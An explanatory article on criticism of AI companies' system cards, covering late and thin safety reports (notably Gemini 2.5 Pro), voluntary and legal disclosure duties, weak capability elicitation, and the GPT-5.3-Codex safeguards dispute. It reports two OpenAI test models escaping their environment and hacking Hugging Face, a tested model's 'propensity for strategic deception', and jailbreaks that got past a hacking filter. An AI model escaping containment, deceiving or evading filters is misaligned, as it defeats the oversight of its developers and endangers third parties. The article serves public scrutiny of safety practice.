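# Criticism of AI companies' system cards: late, incomplete and hard to verify

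## What system cards are and what AI companies promised to publish

A system card is a report that an AI company publishes about a new model. It describes what the model can do, how the company's staff tested it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, what safeguards it has, and why they judge it safe to release. Google calls its version a model card, and the two names mean the same thing here. Since 2025 critics have complained that the reports come late, leave out too much, or describe a model that outsiders cannot confirm is the one people use.

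*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that developers attach a short document to each trained model, giving its intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. Companies later extended the format to general-purpose models, adding tests of whether the model could help with weapons or hacking and a description of the filters and monitoring around it.

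### One card, from test results to release

One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which is dated 22 September 2026, the same day as the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The company reports gains over the previous model, Opus 5, in coding, computer use, mathematics and long professional tasks.

Most of the argument about system cards concerns another kind of test, the dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model could give serious help with grave harm, such as making a biological weapon or mounting a cyberattack. The result depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means using tools, prompts and repeated attempts to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails when testers make little effort may still succeed when someone tries harder.

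Each company compares the results with its safety framework, the rules it has published on which capabilities require which safeguards. A threshold is the test result or capability level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, the company will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development.

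Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Its argument against CB-2 relies largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model it had already placed below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and did no better on several of the weaknesses that had led to the earlier decision. The comparison therefore gives little new evidence to readers who doubt that decision.

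Anthropic also considers whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. It relies partly on internal measures, which do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. The company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as low and refers readers to its separate *Risk Report* (August 2026). The changes listed in that report include updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons, so anyone comparing verdicts across successive cards has to check whether the thresholds changed in between.

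Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological protections it already applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It also temporarily set a wider safety margin against cyber misuse while it works to reduce how often its automatic filters block harmless requests. The company published unfavourable results too. In agent settings with the production safeguards switched off, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated.

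Outside testing plays a smaller part. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR was unpaid, had access to the model for 10 business days and tested the model's capabilities on five tasks. It drafted a summary for the card, which Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final version. METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the card, Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". The two statements are compatible, but someone reading quickly could take Anthropic's to mean that METR had carried out an audit.

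Anthropic based its release decision on all of this. It found that the model had CB-1 capabilities and released it with the matching safeguards. A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold. GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections, which the model's *Safety overview* describes.

### Timing, completeness, verifiability

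The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them, sets the thresholds and writes the report. There are decent reasons for this, since the developer has the model before anybody else does and employs the people who know it best. But small choices can change the results. For *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a card for revised versions of an existing model, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings available, because most usage happens there. That is a fair way to measure everyday behaviour, but it is much less informative about how the models behave when a user chooses a higher setting.

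Critics' complaints fall under three heads.

- **Timing:** whether the report is out by the time people can use the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose card appeared weeks after the model, is the best-known case.
- **Completeness:** whether the report contains enough about the tests, the elicitation and the reasoning for a reader to judge the company's conclusion.
- **Verifiability:** whether an outsider can check the report against the model that people actually use.

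One product name can cover several snapshots (fixed versions of a model), which makes a system card's results harder to verify. When OpenAI released the August versions of GPT-5.6, the July versions stayed in use in two of its products, Codex and Work. OpenAI distinguished them by month in the system card. Without such labels, users cannot know which snapshot produced the published numbers.

A system card can lack detail even when it is published on time, and a thorough card can describe a version of the model that the company has since replaced. It therefore matters which of these failings companies promised to avoid.

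### The voluntary promises

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of voluntary commitments to the Biden administration (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The sixth commitment in the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is to publish a report on each significant new model that a company releases to the public, if the model falls within the commitments' scope. The report should describe the company's safety tests, the model's main limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and what adversarial testing found. Companies need to publish information about dangerous capabilities only to the extent that it is "responsible to publicly disclose".

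The commitment sets no deadline for publishing the report, although a preamble mentions testing products before release and making the results public. Its scope is also unclear. It applies to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and GPT-4 and Claude 2 are among the examples of that frontier. If the frontier is fixed at its 2023 level, the commitment covers almost every major model released since, but if it moves as models improve, a company that releases the second-best model in the world does not have to publish a report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the threshold as the state of the art at the time of the pledge and judged Gemini 2.5 Pro "almost certainly" in scope.

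No one can enforce these promises. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies meant the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so a company could now argue that later laws have replaced them.

The second set dates from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed at first, among them Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and the UK government had added more names to its official page by February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats the White House pledge to report publicly on capabilities and limitations. Critics lean mainly on two of its numbered commitments:

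- **Commitment I:** signatories will assess the risks of their frontier models or systems at several stages, including "before deploying" them. They should also take account, "as appropriate", of tests by their own staff and by outsiders.
- **Commitment VIII:** signatories will "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" and academics take part in assessing those risks.

These commitments support some complaints better than others. Commitment I is a promise to assess before release, so a company that tests a model in time but publishes the results after release has technically kept it. The text also does not define "deploying", so a company could argue that an "experimental" or "preview" release does not count. The words "if at all" in Commitment VIII allow a company to answer that no outsider took part, but it must still give an answer.

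Commitment VII adds a general duty of public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. The only obligation with a deadline was to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France. The Seoul text does not specify who would enforce the commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, concedes in its briefing *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that they were voluntary and "not enforced in any jurisdiction".

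### The legal duties

European law has an enforcer, but the main report it calls for goes to a regulator rather than the public. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that carry "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice finished in July 2025 or by other means. The code's drafting chairs call it "a voluntary tool" in a statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute.

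Companies that sign the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before they place a model on the market. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the report sets out how the company identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. Signatories have to publish a summarised version only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. A company could therefore meet the AI Office's requirements on time and still publish its system card late or with little detail.

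According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules apply to new models from 2 August 2025, and from 2 August 2026 the European Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall.

California came closest to requiring system cards by law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

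Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an older one. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card that contains this information satisfies the law.

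The statute is much firmer on timing than anything the companies had promised. It defines "deploy" as, roughly, letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or build it into other software. A company can't avoid the duty just by calling a release "experimental", but the definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and a company might try to rely on that exclusion.

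The law is looser about completeness. It requires only summaries, and these need to cover only catastrophic risks. It defines those as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a weapons attack or a model's escape from control. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

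The law does least to make reports verifiable. A large developer must disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments, but it doesn't have to involve them in any given one. It also decides, in its own framework, when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. Under the law's approach, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check.

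Only California's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. Large developers can be fined for missing reports, making materially false statements or breaking their own safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges in a complaint that OpenAI broke its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex.

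The duty to publish begins only when a developer deploys a model. Large developers must also send California periodic summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the law's disclosure rules did not cover the incident and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The following month, the company asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. An industry executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said the extra costs could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals.

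California's government has since proposed going further. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. These are still recommendations, but two bills that Newsom had recently signed prepare for them. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

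## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a safety report published weeks after the model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling the model its most intelligent so far, and published no safety report with it. Neither California's law nor the EU's rules applied yet, so critics could hold the company only to its voluntary promises. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, a newsletter article from the same week, noted that the launch announcement did not contain the word "safety". It argued that without a system card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

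According to Nolan and Kahn, a Google spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that staff had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release, and that model cards were "forthcoming". (Assurance evaluations are tests by people outside the team that built the model.) A week later, Google still had not published a card. It also had not answered the reporters' questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, or its US counterpart had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro.

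### The "experimental" label

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the model was an "experimental" release, TIME later reported. Doshi said Google planned to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback, improve it, and publish a card at the production launch.

By then the release was no longer limited. In the Gemini app, Google had first offered the model to subscribers paying $19.99 a month. The technology news site 9to5Google reported that Google began opening it to all free users on 29 March, the Saturday after launch. TIME puts the number of free users in the hundreds of millions. In *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already called it "a rather widespread release" for something marked experimental.

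Google's own documents weaken the explanation further. The first card's title referred to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", which suggested that a later model had replaced the experimental one. But Google had run the card's benchmark tests on the experimental version of 25 March, and a footnote in the May update confirms that the "Preview" model was that same version. So Google had not revised the model in response to feedback between releasing it in March and documenting it in April.

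### What the first card left out

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight, of which about two deal with safety. The card gives five automated scores, three of which compare how often the model broke content rules with how often the older Gemini 1.5 Pro did. It covers dangerous capabilities in a single list item, which states that Google ran evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework but gives no results. Google said a separate report was "coming soon".

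Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that he said it lacked the results of key safety tests, such as attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. He suggested that Google either "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model" or had a new policy of holding back results until a full release. He also worried about Google's plan to publish its more complete report only "once per model family", since versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the base model.

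Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said the card contained too little information and came too late for anyone to verify Google's public commitments. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, noted that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Gülen (2025) relays both complaints in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, along with a third, that the card never mentions the Frontier Safety Framework. The third is wrong, because the card mentions the framework in one line, although that line gives no results.

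### What Google had tested, and when

On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counts eight of those pages on frontier risks and half a page on external evaluations.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as revised on 9 May, puts the model below every "critical capability level", the thresholds in Google's framework. But the model had reached a lower alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. On a new set of hacking challenges, it solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its safeguards. This is the clearest example of why the delay mattered, because people had been using the model for at least 34 days before they could read that it had reached the alert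 threshold.

The May revision of the card gave different scores for the same March model than the first card had in April. The reduction in text-safety violations went from 3.6 points to 7.0, and the gain in following instructions safely fell from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google attributes the differences to improved tests and warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores.

The longer card also bears on Bankston's question about unfinished testing. Google sets its alert thresholds well below the critical levels and assumes that if one model stays under an alert threshold, models built before the next round of testing will stay under the critical level. Google writes that the Gemini 2.0 results had therefore already made it confident that Gemini 2.5 would probably stay below the critical levels. This suggests a third possibility, that Google approved the release partly on the older model's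 results and finished testing the new one later.

Neither card dates the dangerous-capability tests, so this remains a guess. The April card places its evaluations "prior to release", but that could mean the release of the "preview", and Google dropped the phrase when it rewrote the sentence for the longer card. In any case, the inference from an older model is weakest when the new one is much better. Google says in *Gemini 2.5*, its technical report of June 2025, that it ran its full set of tests because Gemini 2.5 Pro "showed marked improvements across the board".

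### The unnamed testers

The longer card mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them or giving their findings. This left a gap in the reported evidence on chemical risks, because Google's staff used multiple-choice questions but ran no open-ended expert assessment. The card instead noted that the external testers covered chemistry.

The technical report supplied much of the missing information. It covers versions up to one labelled 06-17, so it came out at least 84 days after the first release. Google paid several outside groups to test the model. They had access for a number of weeks, could turn off the safety filters and chose their own methods. The group that tested chemical and biological risks found the model's answers often accurate but too general to enable a malicious actor. The cybersecurity testers found the model markedly more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

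These groups tested a version labelled 05-06, a date six weeks after the first public release on 25 March, and did not test the final version. Some outside testing may have started earlier, since the April card already mentioned external testers, but nothing Google published shows that any outsider tested the model before its release. The report describes the groups only as "civil society and commercial organizations".

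### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to the chief executive of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. Its volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. TIME and Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025) both reported 60 signatories, while the page for PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, from both Houses of Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They include the former defence secretary Lord Browne and the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron. The letter does not ask for the halt to AI development that PauseAI campaigns for. Joseph Miller, the group's UK director, told TIME that the group had singled out Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

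The letter accuses Google of releasing the model without a safety report, following it with a "minimal" card, and refusing to tell journalists whether government agencies had taken part in testing. It makes three demands:

1. Define deployment so that a publicly accessible model counts as deployed.
2. Publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
3. State, for each release, which government agencies and independent third parties tested the model, and exactly when.

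Parts of the letter were out of date by August. It says the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations" but does not mention the 17-page version or the June report, which has three pages on the subject. PauseAI's background paper does acknowledge the later reports, but objects that none of them names the testers or states whether governments were involved.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson told TIME that Google puts its models through "rigorous safety checks", some of them by UK AISI and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The company also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers. But it told the magazine that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. The institute's checks therefore can't have informed the decision to release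 the model, although the spokesperson's statement suggests they could have.

| Date in 2025 | What Google disclosed | Days after release | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | First card | 22 | Not mentioned |
| 28 April | 17-page card | 34 | Mentioned, not named |
| June | Technical report | At least 84 | Work described, not named |
| 29 August | Statement to the press | 157 | UK AISI and three others named |

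### Did Google break its promises?

In its paper, PauseAI says Google broke the spirit of Commitment I, the Seoul promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and explicitly broke Commitment VIII, the promise to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved.

The accusation under Commitment I is hard to prove. PauseAI's evidence is that the first report came late and did not mention external testing. But a late report does not breach a promise to assess, the commitment lets companies decide when external evaluations are appropriate, and Google says it tested before release. To show a breach, a critic would need evidence that those early tests were too limited to count as an assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's reliance on Gemini 2.0 gives that argument some support but does not settle it.

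The case under Commitment VIII is stronger. A government body received the model, and Google published several versions of the card and a long technical report without mentioning this, even though reporters had asked in April. Keeping the commercial groups anonymous is probably not a breach, because the commitment doesn't require companies to name their testers, and the June report explains how those groups worked. But companies must explain the role of outsiders, and governments are the commitment's first example. Google could answer that the commitment has no deadline and that it gave the explanation in August, but on that reading the commitment is of little use to anyone who had to decide in April whether to trust the model.

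Whether the card was late depends on when deployment begins. If it begins when the public can use the model, the first card was 22 days late, or 18 days counting from when Google opened the model to free users. If it begins at the production launch, as Doshi's account implies, the card was early, because on 9 May Google still described general availability as upcoming. The first definition, which the letter uses, fits the purpose of the commitments better, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use an experimental model just as well as a finished one. California's SB 53 is now closer to that definition too.

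A short grace period is arguably reasonable, since a same-day deadline could push staff to rush the tests or the write-up. The letter's second demand, for a published timeline, would allow one. For example, a promise to report within 30 days of public release would satisfy it. Google had promised a card without committing to a date.

### Late and missing reports elsewhere

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had also released a product before publishing its safety report. Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, came out in February 2025, and the safety report followed 22 days later, according to TIME. Gemini's first card came after the same delay. OpenAI, too, said it had tested the product rigorously.

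In April 2025, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which did have a report, scored higher on many benchmarks. But as Kahn and Nolan point out, OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks below the company's threshold. Without a report, outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. Exempting a model is arguably more serious than publishing its report three weeks late, since a company that exempts every model except its best can leave widely used products permanently undocumented.

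There is less evidence about Grok 4. TIME reported at the end of August 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had not yet released a safety report for the model, which came out in July. The article includes no response from xAI about this.

### Google's later reports

Google has since reported more fully on its largest models. For Gemini 3 Pro, it published a model card and a separate document on dangerous capabilities, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google says there that it runs its early-warning tests for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. That wording seems to cover an "experimental" release, which would partly meet the letter's first demand, although it applies to testing and not publication.

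The report gives outside testers' findings risk by risk, including unflattering ones. The testers found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation. Google again did not name the testers, who had examined a "similar earlier version" of the model. It does name Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a laboratory trial of how much AI models help novices with biological work, but that trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader commenting on Zvi's post about the report pointed out that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts Google gives.

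Checking whether Google publishes on time has also become harder. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro card had an exact date, as did Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August. The safety report and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) are dated only "November 2025", so readers can't tell from the documents whether they came out on launch day.

Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is likewise dated only "May 2026", and it is much less detailed. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for training data, known limitations and safety policies. For most dangerous capabilities, Google relies on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and argues that 3.5 Flash has no meaningful new abilities in those areas. Google ran additional tests for cybersecurity, where earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold. It states that 3.5 Flash remains below the critical level, but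 the card gives no scores and mentions no outside testers.

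## AI Lab Watch and The Midas Project: do the test results support the safety claims?

A system card can come out on launch day with many test scores and still not make clear why the company thinks the model is safe. Zach Stein-Perlman made this complaint throughout much of 2025 on two websites, AI Lab Watch, which graded companies on their safety practices, and AI Safety Claims Analysis, which examined their dangerous-capability evaluations. He writes that he worries about future AI causing an existential catastrophe. In July 2025 he gave Anthropic the top overall score, 27%, followed by Google DeepMind at 21% and OpenAI at 17%. For sharing information about risks, he gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 13%. He called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls".

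He stopped maintaining the sites in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the last updates as 15 September for AI Lab Watch and 1 September for AI Safety Claims Analysis.

### Strong scores and missing thresholds

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) finds the same problem at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Each company reports its test results, which are often strong, and concludes that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, but doesn't explain how it reached that conclusion or which results would have led it to a different one. He argues that the reports fail to rule out that the models were dangerous, but doesn't claim that they were.

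His clearest example is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross its High threshold. It reported results from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning it could hardly measure further improvement. On the other three, OpenAI's models matched or clearly beat human experts. A reader would naturally take these results as evidence that o3 had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought otherwise. It may have had good reasons, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

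Google explained its safety claim for Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying that the model did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". Google mentioned open-ended testing but published only the scores from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than a human expert or would be safe even if it were stronger. Google's June technical report later included findings from outside testers, which helped a little.

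Anthropic's case was harder to follow because it reached different verdicts on two models it released together. It said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and needed stronger safeguards, but that Claude Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern". The card listed thresholds for many tests, mostly without explaining what they meant or which ones the decision depended on. Stein-Perlman calls two of them "absurd". Anthropic also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous. Anthropic had said of the earlier Sonnet 3.7 that one biology test was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. It later reported that the Claude 4 models were below that test's threshold, but did not repeat the warning.

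He found similar gaps in the cybersecurity sections, though he conceded that Google's scores were low enough to suggest its model was safe. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but its Deep Research tool solved 70% of them. Readers can't judge OpenAI's claim without knowing what success rate would count as sufficient.

Companies can reasonably withhold details that might help an attacker, but that reason hardly applies to a passing score. Stein-Perlman thought explaining the results and saying what would change the company's mind "should be easy", and he seems right.

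### Weak elicitation

Stein-Perlman also complains that the scores are too low because the companies often do a poor job of eliciting what the models can do. Testers may withhold a tool the model needs, or mark it as failing when it gives up early or formats an answer wrongly. Real users can fix such problems. He gives three examples where changing the method changed the score a lot.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
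|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | Who ran the test |
| One set of Meta's cybersecurity tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers improved the elicitation |
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | Google DeepMind counted several attempts |

RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. Anthropic's newer model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 on the same part, 0.03 more than Sonnet 3.6. The gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times as large. Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's, citing differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. He concedes there might be a fine reason for the gap but says the company should explain it either way.

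In Meta's case, the other researchers let the model reason step by step and use tools. He notes that Meta correctly concluded that the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities. But Meta had based that conclusion on tests that could not have detected them.

The Google DeepMind example depends on how a company counts repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it solves the task at least once about 65% of the time. The same model looks weak with one attempt and fairly strong with ten. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it thought developers could probably raise a 10% success rate quite easily.

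This calculation applies to a single task, not to an average over many. If a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, its average is also 10%, but extra attempts add nothing. Extra attempts also matter less when success is hard to recognise. A programmer can run ten versions of some code and keep the one that works, but someone making a pathogen cannot easily test ten protocols. A hacker who needs many tries may also get caught. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives roughly that reason for scoring single attempts on one hacking test, though it allows 12 attempts on another and 16 on a third. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it also counts refusals as correct answers so that they don't hide the model's ability. But it gave the model only one attempt at each of 20 research problems that had delayed its own staff, the practice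 Stein-Perlman had objected to for tests of AI research.

He calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says that public information does not allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that poor elicitation can produce very misleading scores, but not how often it does. Three examples are also not enough to support his broader claim that reported capabilities are "substantially—sometimes massively" weaker than true ones.

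### Objections from readers

One reader of the post asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Another defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require a model to remember things over long periods or keep learning, so a high score overstates how useful the model would be in practice, and poor elicitation matters less. This objection is serious because it could explain how o3 could beat experts on a test and still be of little help to a novice. But the companies should have put this kind of reasoning in their reports. The same reader also could not see why Anthropic had judged Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. A third reader agreed with Stein-Perlman on elicitation, saying that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that anyone who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill.

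Stein-Perlman did not expect test results to much affect companies' safeguards or release decisions, and wrote that maybe such evaluations "don't really matter".

### From missing capabilities to working safeguards

Over the following months, the companies largely stopped making the claim he had attacked. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm, or because safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it. Anthropic moved to the second argument with Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for biology with ChatGPT Agent in July. By the end of August, Google DeepMind and xAI also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

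This made some of the missing explanations less important, because a company that assumes its model has dangerous capabilities doesn't have to prove otherwise. It does have to show that its filters block harmful answers and that its security stops anyone from stealing the model and running it without filters. Anthropic and OpenAI published outlines of their filtering systems and some evidence that they worked. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI said it had "filters" without explaining what they were.

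OpenAI's case for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, is a detailed example of the newer kind of argument. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In simulated networks, it completed 80% of the attack scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI also explained that earlier models had each missed at least one of the three thresholds. This account is much closer to what Stein-Perlman had asked for than the o3 report was.

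The evidence on safeguards is less reassuring. OpenAI hired testers to attack the filter that monitors conversations about hacking. In 1,375 hours, they found six universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a filter on every request in a test set. Other testers spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful content that the filter missed and found 132 cases. UK AISI developed a single-message universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. It worked on about 78% of the forbidden requests OpenAI supplied, with up to 200 tries per request.

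OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the jailbreaks its testers had found. It argued that the filter is only one layer of protection, that finding such jailbreaks takes a lot of effort, and that people who succeed still risk being detected and losing their accounts. Those are reasonable points, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the numbers. But if six universal jailbreaks were acceptable, readers would want to know how many would have been too many. Stein-Perlman's question about capability tests applies equally to safeguard tests.

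### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project publicly accused the company of breaking SB 53, the California law that makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, such as deception or sabotage of research, once a model reaches High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but apparently had not put those safeguards in place.

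OpenAI had already addressed this problem in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal use of a High-cybersecurity model required these safeguards. It said it meant that they are necessary only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, so on this reading the requirement did not apply. It said it would clarify the wording in future versions of the framework.

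The exemption therefore depends on a capability that OpenAI could not measure well. In the same section, OpenAI says it has no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public test of command-line tasks. Elsewhere in the card, it says the hacking results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

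OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently in the card. It could not rule out High capability in hacking, so it assumed the model had it. Its tests for autonomy were weaker, yet it assumed the model lacked that ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, the safeguards would have been required even under its own reading of the framework.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with the law. The spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on the substitute tests, and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Some outside test results also favour the company. Apollo Research reported low rates of covert deception in a near-final version, and the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage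 attacks. OpenAI also disclosed the ambiguity on the day of the release.

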